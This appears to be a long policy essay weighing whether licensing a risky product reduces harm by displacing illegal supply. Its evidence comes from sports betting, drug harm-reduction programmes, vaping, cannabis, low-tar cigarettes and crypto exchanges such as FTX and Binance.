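Supporters can argue that illegal betting would have grown faster under a ban, since offshore sites also work on smartphones and interest in betting might have risen without help from the states. Nobody can rule this out, but the one available comparison offers little support. SoloAzar's *New AGA Data Highlights Persistent Impact of Illegal Gambling in U.S. Industry* reports that illegal gambling of all kinds grew by 22 percent between the AGA's two studies. Illegal sportsbooks' revenue grew by about 32 percent, even though they faced more legal competition than illegal online casinos did. This is weak evidence, since illegal sports betting might have grown faster than other gambling anyway.

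Legal sportsbooks can also help to catch people who fix matches. When police arrested people connected with the National Basketball Association in October 2025, FanDuel said the case illustrated "the stark contrast between legal and illegal betting markets" (Fortune, 2025). Miller told the Senate committee that in recent cases, licensed companies had noticed unusual bets and alerted the leagues and police. He contrasted this with the case of baseball star Shohei Ohtani's former interpreter, who placed thousands of bets through an illegal bookmaker. The debt studies don't capture this benefit. But the number of arrests doesn't measure its size, because arrests would rise if detection improved and also if a bigger betting market tempted more players to cheat.

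People also enjoy betting. Hollenbeck and colleagues think that many and perhaps most bettors find it harmless. Licensed companies also have to pay winners, whereas Pempus notes that withdrawing money from an offshore site can be impossible. These benefits could outweigh the added harm. If illegal betting would have been $100 billion without legalization, the assumptions above imply that legalization added $156 billion in bets and as much harm as $70 billion of illegal betting. To offset that harm, each added dollar would have to bring its bettor a benefit worth at least 45 percent of the harm from a dollar bet illegally. That is easy to believe for someone who deposits $1.39 a quarter, but nearly all the money comes from the heaviest bettors, and it is much less clear that people who can't stop betting benefit from it.

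A state can also approve less than the industry wants. Hollenbeck and colleagues found a clear increase in bankruptcies when they looked at online betting, but none across all states that had legalised any form of sports betting. The comparison isn't clean, because most of those states eventually allowed online betting too. Still, it suggests that a state could avoid much of the debt by licensing betting only at casinos and racetracks. This would presumably add less new betting but also displace less illegal betting, because fewer people would give up an offshore app for a sportsbook they had to drive to. Online bets make up about 91 percent of the total in Hollenbeck and colleagues' data, so a state that bans them gives up most of the market.

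### Why one state's approval pushes others to follow

Betting apps check a customer's current location rather than home address, so people in a state that bans betting can drive across the border and bet on their phones. Goss and Mangrum found that people in counties within 15 miles of a legal state took up betting at about 14 percent of the rate in legal states. The effect on spending shrank with distance and disappeared by about 60 miles.

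This gives states a reason to legalise even if they would all be better off without betting. Suppose that two neighbouring states both ban it. If one legalises, its own residents' betting brings in $10 million in tax but causes $12 million in harm, so it loses $2 million. Visitors from next door pay another $2.5 million in tax, and the harm from their betting falls on their home state, which leaves the first state $0.5 million ahead. The other state now suffers $3 million in harm and collects nothing. It would lose only $2 million if it legalised too, so it does. The first state then loses its visitors, and both end up $2 million worse off than under the bans. Neither gains by restoring its ban alone, because it would then lose $3 million.

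Missouri was roughly like the second state. Its two largest cities, Kansas City and St. Louis, border states where betting was already legal. In early 2025, Missourians were depositing money with sportsbooks at a rate of $348 million a year, most of it probably across the border, and Missouri collected no tax on it. Goss and Mangrum estimate that legalization would raise deposits to $1.88 billion and bring in $188 million at a 10 percent tax rate, or about $43,000 in tax for each additional delinquent loan. For California, where most people live far from any state with legal betting, they estimate about $11,000 per loan. Missouri's voters approved legal betting in November 2024 by fewer than 3,000 votes out of almost 3 million.

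Missouri's case for legalizing sports betting looks weaker under the break-even test than it does financially. Even if every existing deposit moved to a sportsbook licensed in Missouri, only 19 percent of the new total would be displaced use, unless legalization also drew many bettors away from offshore sites. Another state had already been supervising the displaced bets, so moving them wouldn't necessarily make them safer. Missouri had a good financial reason to legalize betting, which was mostly to collect the tax. A federal law could remove this financial pressure, since *Murphy* left Congress free to regulate betting directly.

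### Competition from prediction markets

Licensed sportsbooks now compete with prediction markets, which operate in every state. Users of these markets trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if something happens, and a contract that pays $1 if a team wins is much like a bet on that team. The exchanges operate under the CFTC, the regulator that approved bitcoin perpetuals, and don't obtain state betting licences. According to Miller, sports trading on Kalshi, one of the largest exchanges, grew from $227,000 in 2024 to more than $47 billion in the first months of 2026. Trading volume isn't directly comparable with the amount bet at a sportsbook, since traders can buy and sell the same contract several times during a game.

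Miller objects that these exchanges accept 18-year-olds, while most states require bettors to be 21, and that they pay no state betting taxes. The AGA later estimated the tax lost since 2025 at more than $1.3 billion, according to Indian Gaming's *AGA Projects $29.5B in Legal Wagering on 2026 NFL Season*. The AGA represents the companies that are losing customers, so its estimates of the damage need the same caution as its estimates of illegal betting. The amount bet with legal sportsbooks still rose by 11 percent in 2025. By May 2026, 41 state attorneys general had also challenged the contracts.

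The dispute is partly about what counts as outside supply. A state gambling regulator regards an exchange without a state licence as an outside supplier, and each bettor who moves to it as a failure of channelisation, while the CFTC regards the same exchange as a supervised market. The AGA's estimate of $84 billion in illegal bets excludes prediction markets, as Yardbarker notes, so adding them would make the licensed share of sports betting look smaller.

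Prediction markets also make it harder to measure the effect of legalization. Goss and Mangrum could use states that refused to legalize sports betting as a comparison because most people there lived too far from a legal sportsbook to use one. Now those people can trade sports contracts at home, and their deposits don't appear in the records of the 13 sportsbooks.

A state still deciding whether to license sportsbooks now has more reason to think that people will bet anyway, but it would also need evidence that licensed sportsbooks would draw them away from the exchanges. Congress is in a different position because it has authority over the exchanges. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis have introduced a bill to prohibit sports contracts, which Miller urged Congress to consider.

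## Comparing harm per use: drugs, nicotine and safety devices

Nobody has measured how harmful a legal bet is compared with an illegal one, so any break-even calculation has to assume a figure. Researchers know more about harm per use in drug and tobacco policy, where they can count infections and deaths among people who use a supposedly safer version and people who don't.

Much of this research concerns harm reduction. The Institute of Medicine defines a harm-reduction policy as one based on the assumption that some people will continue the behaviour, and intended to lower the total damage, including the damage from continuing. A policy can meet this definition even if it fails to lower the damage. Collins and Clifasefi (2026), in *Harm-reduction Approaches for Alcohol Use*, complain that people now apply the term to almost any treatment, since every treatment aims to reduce harm somehow.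 They reserve it for measures that target the damage directly, without requiring users to stop or even cut down.

People who argue for licensing a product because others will get it anyway are making a harm-reduction argument, but they often propose selling it to the general public. Many of the best-studied harm-reduction programmes serve only people who already use drugs, so they have much less opportunity to increase drug use.

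### Services for people who already use drugs

A syringe exchange gives sterile needles to people who inject drugs. These replace shared needles, which can carry HIV and hepatitis C, but the drug stays the same. *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission* (2013) pooled 12 studies and estimated that exchanges cut the risk of catching HIV by about a third, though the margin of error just included no effect. In the six better studies, the estimated cut was 58 percent and unlikely to be due to chance. For hepatitis C, *Interventions to prevent HIV and hepatitis C among people who inject drugs* (2022) found sufficient evidence that exchanges reduce infections when combined with methadone or similar treatment, but not that they do so alone.

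Opponents feared that free needles would encourage drug use. In 1995, a National Research Council panel, quoted by the Institute of Medicine, found no credible evidence that needle exchanges increased drug use among their clients, and no sign that more people started injecting. Much of the data came from drug users' own reports.

Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, instead used official records to compare American counties where exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18 percent after an opening, but opioid deaths rose by nearly two per county per year. Most of the harm was in rural counties and in places where the exchange opened after fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, had arrived. Packham suggests that exchanges make injecting easier and give users a place to meet each other. The R Street Institute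 objects, in *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real-world drug environments*, that this explanation is an assumption and contradicts a large body of research.

That objection is only partly fair, because Packham also reports some evidence that hospital visits for drug complications increased. A bigger worry is that the counties that opened exchanges already had higher rates of HIV and opioid deaths, and a county whose drug problem is getting worse has more reason to open one. Packham's method accounts for differences that stay constant over time, but not for a county that opens an exchange just as deaths are about to rise. Her study also conflicts with many others, though most of those date from before fentanyl. Her finding should make a regulator cautious about opening an exchange where drug users can't get treatment.

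Methadone replaces the drug itself with a long-acting opioid that is at least as hard to give up as heroin and that patients usually swallow. *Evaluating the effectiveness of concurrent opioid agonist treatment and physician-based mental health services* cites Ma and colleagues' meta-analysis of 16 studies, in which people outside this kind of treatment died at 2.56 times the rate of people in it, and died of overdoses at 8.1 times the rate. Taken at face value, these results give a harm ratio of about 0.39 for all deaths and 0.12 for overdose deaths. The true ratios are probably higher, because people whose lives are already more stable find it easier to stay in treatment. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* reports high rates of dropout, repeat overdose and death among people who started treatment after an overdose.

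A methadone clinic treats people who are already dependent on opioids, so the concern is that it adds opioid use among patients who would otherwise have quit. This added use is hard to measure. The Institute of Medicine mentions a sample of 406 heroin addicts in which 56 percent had stopped for three years or more without formal help, but methadone patients are mostly people who had tried to stop and failed. The institute also found no evidence that methadone had led more people to start using heroin, though it considered the available tests weak.

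Some countries have gone further and prescribed heroin. *An ethical defense of safer supply* lists Britain, Switzerland, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Spain among the countries where researchers have compared supervised heroin with methadone or morphine. Patients in these programmes typically inject at a clinic, in front of staff. The trials generally found that people who had not done well on methadone used less street heroin when prescribed heroin. They also had more serious side effects than methadone patients, but staff were there to treat them.

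Canada has also tried managed alcohol programmes, which give scheduled drinks to people with severe alcohol problems, partly so that they don't drink products such as methylated spirits. Collins and Clifasefi report that participants drank less and suffered less harm, but nobody has yet run a randomised trial.

### Why supervised sites save lives but barely change the totals

At a supervised consumption site, people take their own street drugs with trained staff in the room. Staff at federally authorised Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024, and nobody died on site, according to *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Garipy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025).

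Their review found much less clear effects on the surrounding population. Two studies with control groups, one each in Ontario and British Columbia, found no significant effect on overdose deaths across the province. Results for smaller areas were mixed. Edmonton had about six fewer deaths a month after its sites opened, while Lethbridge had no change. Toronto neighbourhoods within 500 metres of a site had 67 percent fewer deaths in 2019 than in 2017. The reviewers rated the Toronto study as having a high risk of bias. Garipy and colleagues (2026) later added a correction noting that the study had also run a separate analysis adjusting for differences between neighbourhoods, and still found fewer deaths near the sites.

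These results are consistent. Ontario's sites cover less than 1 percent of the drug use that puts people at risk. Even if they prevented every death from that use, total deaths would fall by only about 1 percent, which no provincial study could detect. Lower harm per use does little to reduce total harm when hardly anyone uses the safer version.

Small numbers also weaken the case for closing sites. Ontario's government is closing its own and, according to Future of Good's *Ontario is closing its supervised consumption sites, calling them a failure*, cited a study that found no increase in deaths after a site closed in Red Deer, Alberta. The study followed 381 former clients and didn't report opioid deaths separately, as ODPRN (2026), an Ontario drug-policy research network, points out. The health information service CATIE notes that the researchers warned they had too little data to detect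 a change in deaths. If 2 percent of such clients die in an ordinary year, about four would die in six months. A 50 percent increase would then mean two more deaths, which could easily be chance.

Crime reports around nine supervised consumption sites in Toronto stayed level or fell over ten years, according to McGill University's *Do supervised consumption sites bring increased crime*. Neighbours of such sites often worry about crime.

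### British Columbia's take-home opioids

In March 2020, British Columbia began letting doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe opioids as a substitute for street drugs, which fentanyl had made far more dangerous. The province called this "safer supply". A patient could get up to 14 tablets of hydromorphone, a strong painkiller, and two morphine capsules a day. Prescribers decided whether anyone had to watch the patient take them. The programme was only for people at risk from street drugs, but a patient who took tablets home could sell them or give them away.

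The patients seem to have benefited. *Effect of Risk Mitigation Guidance for opioid and stimulant dispensations on mortality* (Slaunwhite, Min and colleagues, 2024) matched 5,356 recipients with similar people who didn't get the drugs. Recipients were 61 percent less likely to die in the week after they picked up at least one day's supply, and 55 percent less likely to die of an overdose. Those who picked up four or more days' supply were 91 percent less likely to die. This last figure probably overstates the benefit, since someone who gets to a pharmacy most days is likely to be doing better than someone who can't. Hospital visits for overdose didn't change significantly.

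The province as a whole did worse. *British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2024) compared British Columbia with Manitoba and Saskatchewan up to March 2022 and estimated that the policy had increased hospital stays for opioid poisoning by 63 percent. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (2025), by the same researchers, used six comparison provinces and data to the end of 2023. It estimated an increase of 33 percent for safer supply alone and 58 percent for the period after January 2023, when the province also stopped prosecuting people for carrying small amounts of drugs.

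Neither study found a significant change in deaths, but this is weak evidence that the policy had no effect on them. The death rate before the policy was about 4.5 per 100,000 people per quarter. The later study's margin of error runs from about 3 fewer deaths to about 5 more, so the policy could have prevented two-thirds of opioid deaths or more than doubled them.

Nguyen and colleagues think that diversion explains why recipients did better while the province did worse. Some patients traded their tablets for fentanyl, and the tablets may have attracted new users who thought them safe. A small amount of diversion could be enough, because only about 3 percent of opioid users received safer supply. If 100 users all face the same risk of a fatal overdose, and the risk for three of them falls by 55 percent, the total falls by 1.65 percent. A 1.7 percent increase in the risk for the other 97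 would cancel that. If recipients started at higher risk than other users, which seems likely, the increase would have to be larger.

Diversion is only one possible explanation. The policy began in the same month as the pandemic, and street drugs may have become more dangerous in British Columbia than elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted for pandemic restrictions but had no data on the drugs people were buying. On balance, the evidence that recipients benefited is stronger than the evidence that everyone else was harmed, although a 33 percent rise in hospital stays is too large to ignore.

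The province has since decided that too many tablets were being diverted. From 30 December 2025, all patients must take their doses in front of a health professional, with limited exemptions (Government of British Columbia, 2025). Gamage's *BC restricts safer supply, promises pharmacy crackdown* reports that the number of patients had already dropped from about 5,200 in March 2023 to about 3,900 when the province announced the change. The Discourse's *‘Like a bomb dropping’* reports that the number then fell from 3,869 in January 2025 to 2,959 in May before recovering to 3,282 in July. Some of the people who left may have returned to street drugs, in which case the new rule reduces displacement as well as diversion.

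The government still defends the programme with the 61 and 91 percent figures, but those come from a period when many patients could take their tablets home, so they may not apply under the new rule. The fall in drug deaths from 2,315 in 2024 to 1,826 in 2025 does not show that the rule reduced deaths. The rule covered all patients only at the end of that period, and the statement Island Health published with these figures lists changes in the drug supply as one of several causes.

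### Products that anyone can buy

Vape shops sell to adults without asking for proof that they smoke. E-cigarettes can help those who do smoke to quit. Peter Hajek and colleagues reported in 2019 on a trial of 886 smokers at English stop-smoking services. After a year, 18 percent of those who received e-cigarettes had quit smoking, compared with 10 percent of those who received patches, gum or similar products. However, 80 percent of the quitters in the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while 9 percent of the quitters in the other group were still using a nicotine product.

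Many teenagers also took up vaping. In 2019, more than a quarter of American high-school students said they currently used e-cigarettes, although the figure had fallen below 8 percent by 2024. Whether the harm to new vapers outweighs the benefit to smokers depends on how harmful vaping is. If it is 5 percent as harmful as smoking, by Phillips's formula it takes 19 new vapers to cancel the gain from one smoker who switches, but if it is 20 percent as harmful, it takes four. The long-term risks are still uncertain, and so is the number of young vapers who would otherwise have smoked.

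Canada legalised cannabis for adults in October 2018, partly to take the market away from illegal sellers, and has had a lot of success. In the government's annual Canadian Cannabis Survey, the share of users who usually bought from a legal source rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to over 70 percent in 2023. The share of people who had used cannabis in the past year also rose, from 22 percent in 2018 to 26 percent in 2024.

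These figures allow a rough estimate of the displacement share. Out of every 100 Canadians, 26 now use cannabis. If 72 percent of those buy legally, about 19 are legal customers and 7 are illegal ones. If 22 people would have used cannabis without legalisation, then 15 of the 19 legal customers would otherwise have bought it illegally, so the displacement share is about 79 percent. The share would be higher if cannabis use would have grown anyway. Legalisation therefore reduced harm if legal cannabis is less than 79 percent as harmful as illegal cannabis, which is plausible because legal producers must test for contaminants. But this estimate counts people instead of amounts, and it would be wrong if legal customers now use much more or much stronger cannabis.

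Some of the harm has fallen on people who never chose to use the product. Daniel Myran and colleagues found in 2022 that hospital admissions of young children for cannabis poisoning rose much more in provinces that allowed cannabis sweets than in Quebec, which didn't. A regulator can approve a drug but not every form of it, as Quebec did.

### How much of a safety gain do people throw away?

People may use a product less carefully when it becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975, Sam Peltzman claimed that this had more than cancelled the benefit of safety features in American cars, because drivers who felt protected drove more dangerously. Under a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, people adjust their behaviour to keep their level of risk constant, so no safety device could help for long.

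Later research didn't support either claim. According to the Institute of Medicine, most studies found that drivers sped more but fewer people died overall. Chirinko and Harper estimated in 1993 that air bags cut deaths by 14 to 26 percent. They also found, as Peltzman had, that deaths shifted from people inside cars to pedestrians and cyclists.

Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die in crashes each year. A new device halves an occupant's risk of dying in a crash, but drivers respond by having 20 percent more crashes. Occupant deaths fall from 80 to 48 and pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 24, so the total falls from 100 to 72. Without the extra crashes, the device would have saved 40 lives. A one-third rise in crashes would erase half of that gain, and a two-thirds rise would erase all of it. A study that counted only occupants would miss the added pedestrian deaths and would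 still find a benefit until crashes doubled.

People compensate more for some safety devices than for others. Leonard Evans, whose work the Institute of Medicine cites, found that drivers tend to go faster with better brakes but don't respond to measures they can't see or that matter only once a crash happens. Scottish researchers tested pub glasses that crumble instead of shattering, which seem unlikely to make anyone start more fights. Seat belts have a different weakness, because the most dangerous drivers may be the least likely to wear them.

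Fears that safety measures would encourage riskier sex and drug use have mostly had little support. Four studies found little evidence that more students had sex when schools gave out condoms. In Seattle, students took large numbers of them but used condoms no more often than before, probably because the free ones replaced condoms from elsewhere. A school's condom is no safer than a shop's, so even this high displacement did not reduce harm. Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, had better results. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* describes a Massachusetts study that compared communities by how many people they had trained to use naloxone. Compared with communities that had trained nobody, overdose death rates were 27 percent lower in those that had trained a few people and 46 percent lower in those that had trained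 many.

### Low-tar cigarettes

Compensation did cancel the gain from low-tar cigarettes. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission published tar ratings from a machine that took puffs of a fixed size. Many brands got low ratings because tiny holes in the filter diluted the smoke with air. Smokers who wanted their usual dose of nicotine took bigger puffs, covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or smoked more cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that decades of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health.

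If a cigarette yields half the tar in machine tests but people draw twice as much smoke from it, its harm ratio is 1. Even full displacement of regular cigarettes then leaves total harm unchanged, and any added use increases it. According to the Institute of Medicine, low-tar and filter cigarettes led more people to smoke and led smokers to smoke more cigarettes a day.

No regulator had licensed "light" cigarettes as safer, since companies didn't need permission to sell them. But official tar ratings made the advertising more believable, and smoking-related diseases take so long to develop that the mistaken belief that light cigarettes were safer lasted for decades. In 2009 Congress barred companies from labelling cigarettes "light", "low" or "mild" without the FDA's permission. To avoid the same mistake, a regulator should ask for evidence from people using the product as they normally would.

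### Which mistake is worse?

The Institute of Medicine argued that wrongly accepting a product as safer should worry regulators more than wrongly rejecting one that is safer. A bad approval can create users who find it hard to quit, and tobacco companies had misled the public before.

The cost of each mistake determines how sure a regulator needs to be. Let A be the harm from approving a product that doesn't work, B the harm from refusing one that does, and p the probability that it works. Approval has the lower expected harm when:

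p > A / (A + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should approve anything more likely than not to work. If a wrong approval is three times as bad, the product needs a 75 percent chance of working. The institute didn't say how much more weight a wrong approval deserves, and no single figure would suit every product. A regulator who has already included lasting damage in A shouldn't also demand extra proof because of it, since that would count the damage twice.

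Refusing to approve a product that works can do great harm. Suppose that 1,000 people would enter methadone treatment if they could, and that 1 percent of patients die each year. At the death rates Ma and colleagues found, about 10 of the 1,000 would die in a year with treatment and about 26 without it. Each year of delay would therefore lead to about 16 more deaths, or fewer if healthier people are more likely to stay in treatment. Officials get less blame for these deaths than for deaths from an approved product, which gives them a reason to be too cautious even when no rule requires it.

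The institute's case is strongest for products like the one it was examining. It noted that tobacco's effects would take decades to establish, unlike those of the other measures it had compared. When results arrive within a year or two, as with overdose deaths, a regulator can correct a wrong approval much sooner, so A is smaller.

Limiting access also makes A smaller. If a wrong approval would do 300 units of harm and a wrong refusal 100, the threshold is 75 percent. If the regulator approves the product only for existing users, a mistake might do 50 units of harm, while success would still prevent 80, so the product needs only a 38 percent chance of working.

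### Is limited access the reason these programmes work?

Limited access keeps the displacement share high, so even a modest improvement in safety reduces total harm, but limited programmes reach fewer people. Suppose 100 people use an outside product that does each of them one unit of harm. A restricted programme moves 10 of them to a safer version and adds no new users, while general sale moves 60 and adds 60 new users.

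| Total harm | Restricted programme | General sale |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 | 100 |
| Safer version 40 percent as harmful | 94 | 88 |
| Safer version 60 percent as harmful | 96 | 112 |

General sale does more good than restricted access if the product is much safer than the one it replaces, but more damage if it is only somewhat safer. E-cigarettes may therefore pass the test even though they attract teenagers, and a regulator who is unsure about the harm ratio should prefer to start with restricted access.

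It is harder to say whether profit matters. A company that earns more when use grows has a reason to recruit new customers and exaggerate how safe its product is, and cigarette companies did both. But most of the restricted programmes here are also public or charitable, so their success could be due to either the restrictions or the lack of a profit motive. There are exceptions. Many American methadone clinics operate for profit, and carmakers profit from cars with air bags. British Columbia may have ended up with more overdoses even though only patients and their dealers made money when patients sold their tablets.

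A regulator can limit access to existing users at first and widen it later if the results are good, much as some AI developers release a model to trusted customers first. Limiting access protects the public only as long as the first users can't pass the product on.

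## Checking that the licence controls the operator: crypto exchanges

A licence condition, such as a limit on who may use a product, works only if the licensee follows it. The oversight argument's fifth premise is that the regulator can ensure this. Crypto exchanges are a good test because several have run a licensed business in one country and an offshore business beyond that country's regulators, under the same owner and often the same name. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its customers' losses depended largely on which part of the company held their money.

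### What an exchange holds

In stock markets, separate firms usually match trades, hold investors' shares and lend them money. A crypto exchange often does all three, and may also trade against its own customers. Someone who buys a bitcoin there usually gets an entry in the company's database, while the coin stays in a wallet the company controls. Until many customers withdraw at once, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company still has the coin.

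Suppose an exchange owes its customers 1,000 bitcoin and lends 400 of them to a trading firm with the same owner. A licence can forbid this by requiring segregation (keeping customers' assets apart from the company's). An auditor can catch it, but only by comparing the 600 bitcoin the exchange still has with the 1,000 it owes. Capital rules make the company keep enough of its own money that it isn't tempted to use its customers'. The regulator can also inspect the exchange without waiting for a complaint, and limit the products it sells.

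### Four parts of FTX

The main exchange, FTX.com, operated from the Bahamas and did not accept Americans. The Bahamas had registered its local subsidiary under a 2020 law on digital assets, though people often call the exchange unregulated. The exchange's terms of service told customers that they still owned their coins, but it lent their assets to Alameda Research, a trading firm that also belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Most of the money had gone by the time the Bahamian securities regulator froze the subsidiary's assets. The regulator said that any transfers to Alameda would have been made without customers' consent and might have been illegal.

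In March 2023, the managers who took over FTX in bankruptcy told creditors that, by a preliminary count, Alameda had borrowed a net $9.3 billion from FTX.com and that they had located about $2.2 billion of assets at the exchange. Only $694 million of those assets was cash or easily sold cryptocurrency, according to Unchained. *FTX execs 'joked internally' about losing track of millions in assets* (Daniel, 2023) describes a later report in which the same managers accused executives of misusing customer funds and stifling dissent.

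FTX US served Americans under state money-transmission licences. Such licences generally require a company to hold enough safe assets to cover what it owes customers, but many states had never settled how this requirement applied to crypto. No federal agency supervised FTX US as an exchange. PYMNTS's *FTX Crypto Bankruptcy Filing Shows $8.6 Billion Shortfall* reports that neither FTX US nor FTX.com generally kept customers' coins in segregated wallets. FTX's bankruptcy managers located $191 million at FTX US, while customers were claiming $335 million.

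That gap may have had a different cause from the one at FTX.com. CryptoSlate's *FTX finds only 1 BTC out of 1,591 customer-owned* reports that unauthorised transfers had taken another $139 million from wallets tentatively linked to FTX US. With that money, FTX US would have had $330 million, almost enough to cover the claims. Alameda's part in the shortfall is unclear. The Block's *FTX stakeholder report shows 'massive shortfall' of assets* says that Alameda owed FTX US $107 million, but Unchained says that FTX US owed Alameda that amount. Unchained's version fits the other figures better, since FTX US owed related companies $283 million and they owed it only $155 million. So FTX US may have lost its customers' money mainly through bad security. Segregation alone wouldn't have prevented that, but a rule about where to store the coins might have.

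Japan began licensing exchanges after the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox failed in 2014, and it required FTX Japan to keep customers' assets separate from its own and hold 95 percent of them in offline "cold storage" to protect them from hackers, according to CoinGeek's *FTX Japan resumes withdrawals, shows regulations can protect investors*. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Japan's financial regulator ordered the subsidiary to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan also had net assets of about 10 billion yen ($74 million) that September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTX Unit in Japan Becomes First to Resume Customer Withdrawals* (2023). Customers could withdraw again from 21 February 2023.

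FTX also owned LedgerX, a small American derivatives exchange that the CFTC had supervised since 2017. LedgerX had to keep customers' property separate from its own, hold enough capital for up to a year's operating costs and have an independent accountant audit its digital assets every year. Three weeks after FTX collapsed, Rostin Behnam, who then chaired the CFTC, told senators that LedgerX had not filed for bankruptcy and that its customers' property was secure (Behnam, 2022, *Why Congress Needs to Act*).

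| Part of FTX | Permission | Customers' assets at the collapse | Return of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX.com | Bahamian registration | Mostly missing | Payments from February 2025, at November 2022 prices |
| FTX US | State money-transmission licences | Partly missing | Payments from February 2025, at November 2022 prices |
| FTX Japan | Japanese exchange registration | Segregated | Withdrawals from February 2023, in the original assets |
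| LedgerX | CFTC registrations | Segregated | Business continued |

The difference was larger than the dates suggest. The bankruptcy court valued each bitcoin at about $16,871, its price when FTX failed. In February 2025, FTX.com and FTX US customers with claims of up to $50,000 received about 119 percent of them, so someone who had owned one bitcoin got roughly $20,000 when a bitcoin was worth about $95,000. FTX Japan customers had been able to withdraw the bitcoin itself two years earlier. FTX.com and FTX US customers with larger claims waited longer. By the end of September 2025, those at FTX.com had received 78 percent of their claims and those at FTX US 95 percent. Even these payments depended on luck, because some of FTX's investments, including a stake in Anthropic, had risen in value.

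Behnam said of LedgerX, "This is regulation working." He is probably right about segregating customers' assets, since both parts of FTX that kept those assets safe had segregated them and the two that lost them had not. But four cases from one company aren't enough to separate the effect of a licence from other causes. FTX had bought LedgerX in 2021 and Liquid, the exchange behind FTX Japan, in 2022, so each had its own systems and FTX had little time to merge them with the rest of the company. LedgerX customers also had to deposit in advance the full amount they could lose, which made a sudden failure unlikely. And a Japanese licence hadn't stopped hackers from stealing more than $90 million from Liquid in 2021.

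The licences also did not protect anyone else. CFTC rules required LedgerX to be kept separate from the other FTX companies, which protected its customers. But Behnam acknowledged that the CFTC therefore had no authority to examine those companies and could not see how they treated customers' property. If a senator had asked him in October 2022 whether FTX was sound, he could have given a correct and reassuring answer, but only about LedgerX.

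Behnam later said that his agency could have prevented the collapse if FTX had been registered with it as an exchange, according to Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*. He was asking Congress for more power at the time, and his claim holds only if FTX.com would have registered in a country whose customers it had given up. He also argued that "folks will find a way" to reach offshore exchanges despite a ban, and noted that 2 percent of the affected customers were American. The true share may be higher, since some Americans may have hidden where they lived, but the figure hardly suggests that the ban was useless.

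### Binance and its American arm

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, offered Americans a separate exchange, Binance.US, from September 2019 and said it was blocking them from the main one, but it kept serving many of them there. According to a CFTC lawsuit filed in March 2023, Binance classed about 16 percent of its accounts as American in its own records for August 2020. Staff encouraged some of the biggest American traders to supply new details suggesting they were outside the United States.

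In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to operating an unlicensed money-transmitting business, failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering and violating sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion. The Justice Department put Binance's profit from American users between 2017 and 2022 at more than $1.6 billion. The company's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

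Binance.US made it look as though American customers had moved to a supervised exchange, when many of the most valuable ones hadn't. As with Dutch gambling, data from the licensed accounts alone couldn't have revealed this. In its own lawsuit, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went further. It quoted a consultant's 2018 proposal for an American company that would attract regulators' attention and shield the main exchange, and alleged that Binance had followed much of it. The SEC dropped the case in May 2025, so no court ruled on the allegation.

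### Borrowed credibility

A licence can also make the unlicensed business more attractive, which regulators call the halo effect. Customers see one brand and may not know which company holds their money, or which of its products a regulator has examined.

In August 2022 the agency that insures American bank deposits told FTX US to stop implying that this insurance covered its customers. Gemini, a New York exchange licensed as a trust company, offered customers interest on their coins through a programme called Earn. Gemini passed the coins to Genesis Global Capital, a lender that New York didn't license, although its sister company held a New York crypto licence. Genesis froze withdrawals days after FTX failed, and Earn customers waited until May 2024 to get most of their coins back. New York's regulator fined Gemini $37 million, partly for failing to check Genesis properly.

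This effect can make approval increase total harm even if the licensed arm is perfectly safe. Suppose 100 people use offshore exchanges, and each suffers one unit of harm. A regulator licenses the local arm of one exchange, and 20 of them move to it. But the licence also makes the brand look respectable, and 25 newcomers open accounts with its offshore exchange because it offers more coins and higher leverage. Offshore use rises to 105, so the displacement share is negative and total harm rises by five units.

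Nobody seems to have measured how many customers the halo effect attracts, and a regulator might not count all of them. If the 25 newcomers live abroad, an American agency that considers only Americans would count the licence as a success. The easiest remedy is to make the offshore business use a different name, though this would also remove one of the company's reasons for wanting a licence.

### Where customers go when rules tighten

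The most dramatic figures come from India, which in July 2022 began withholding 1 percent of the value of each crypto sale as an advance payment of tax. This matters little to someone who sells once a year, but a trader who sells an entire holding 50 times would have almost 40 percent of it withheld and would have to wait for a refund of anything not owed. The Esya Centre, a think tank in Delhi, estimated that trading on Indian exchanges fell by 81 percent over the next three and a half months. It later estimated that Indians traded about $42 billion on offshore platforms in the year to July 2023, more than 90 percent of their total crypto trading.

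The Esya Centre recommended cutting the rate to 0.01 percent, as Indian exchanges were lobbying for, and the exchanges used its figures in their campaign. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because the price of bitcoin more than halved between April and July 2022 and India had introduced a 30 percent tax on crypto profits that April. Still, frequent traders had such a strong reason to leave that only a very large error would reverse the conclusion that they did.

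In December 2023 India's financial intelligence unit accused nine offshore exchanges, including Binance, of operating illegally and asked for their websites to be blocked. Apple and Google removed the exchanges' apps from their Indian stores. Within months Binance had registered, paid a fine of about $2.25 million and returned. Offshore supply had responded strongly to India's tax, and it also responded to enforcement.

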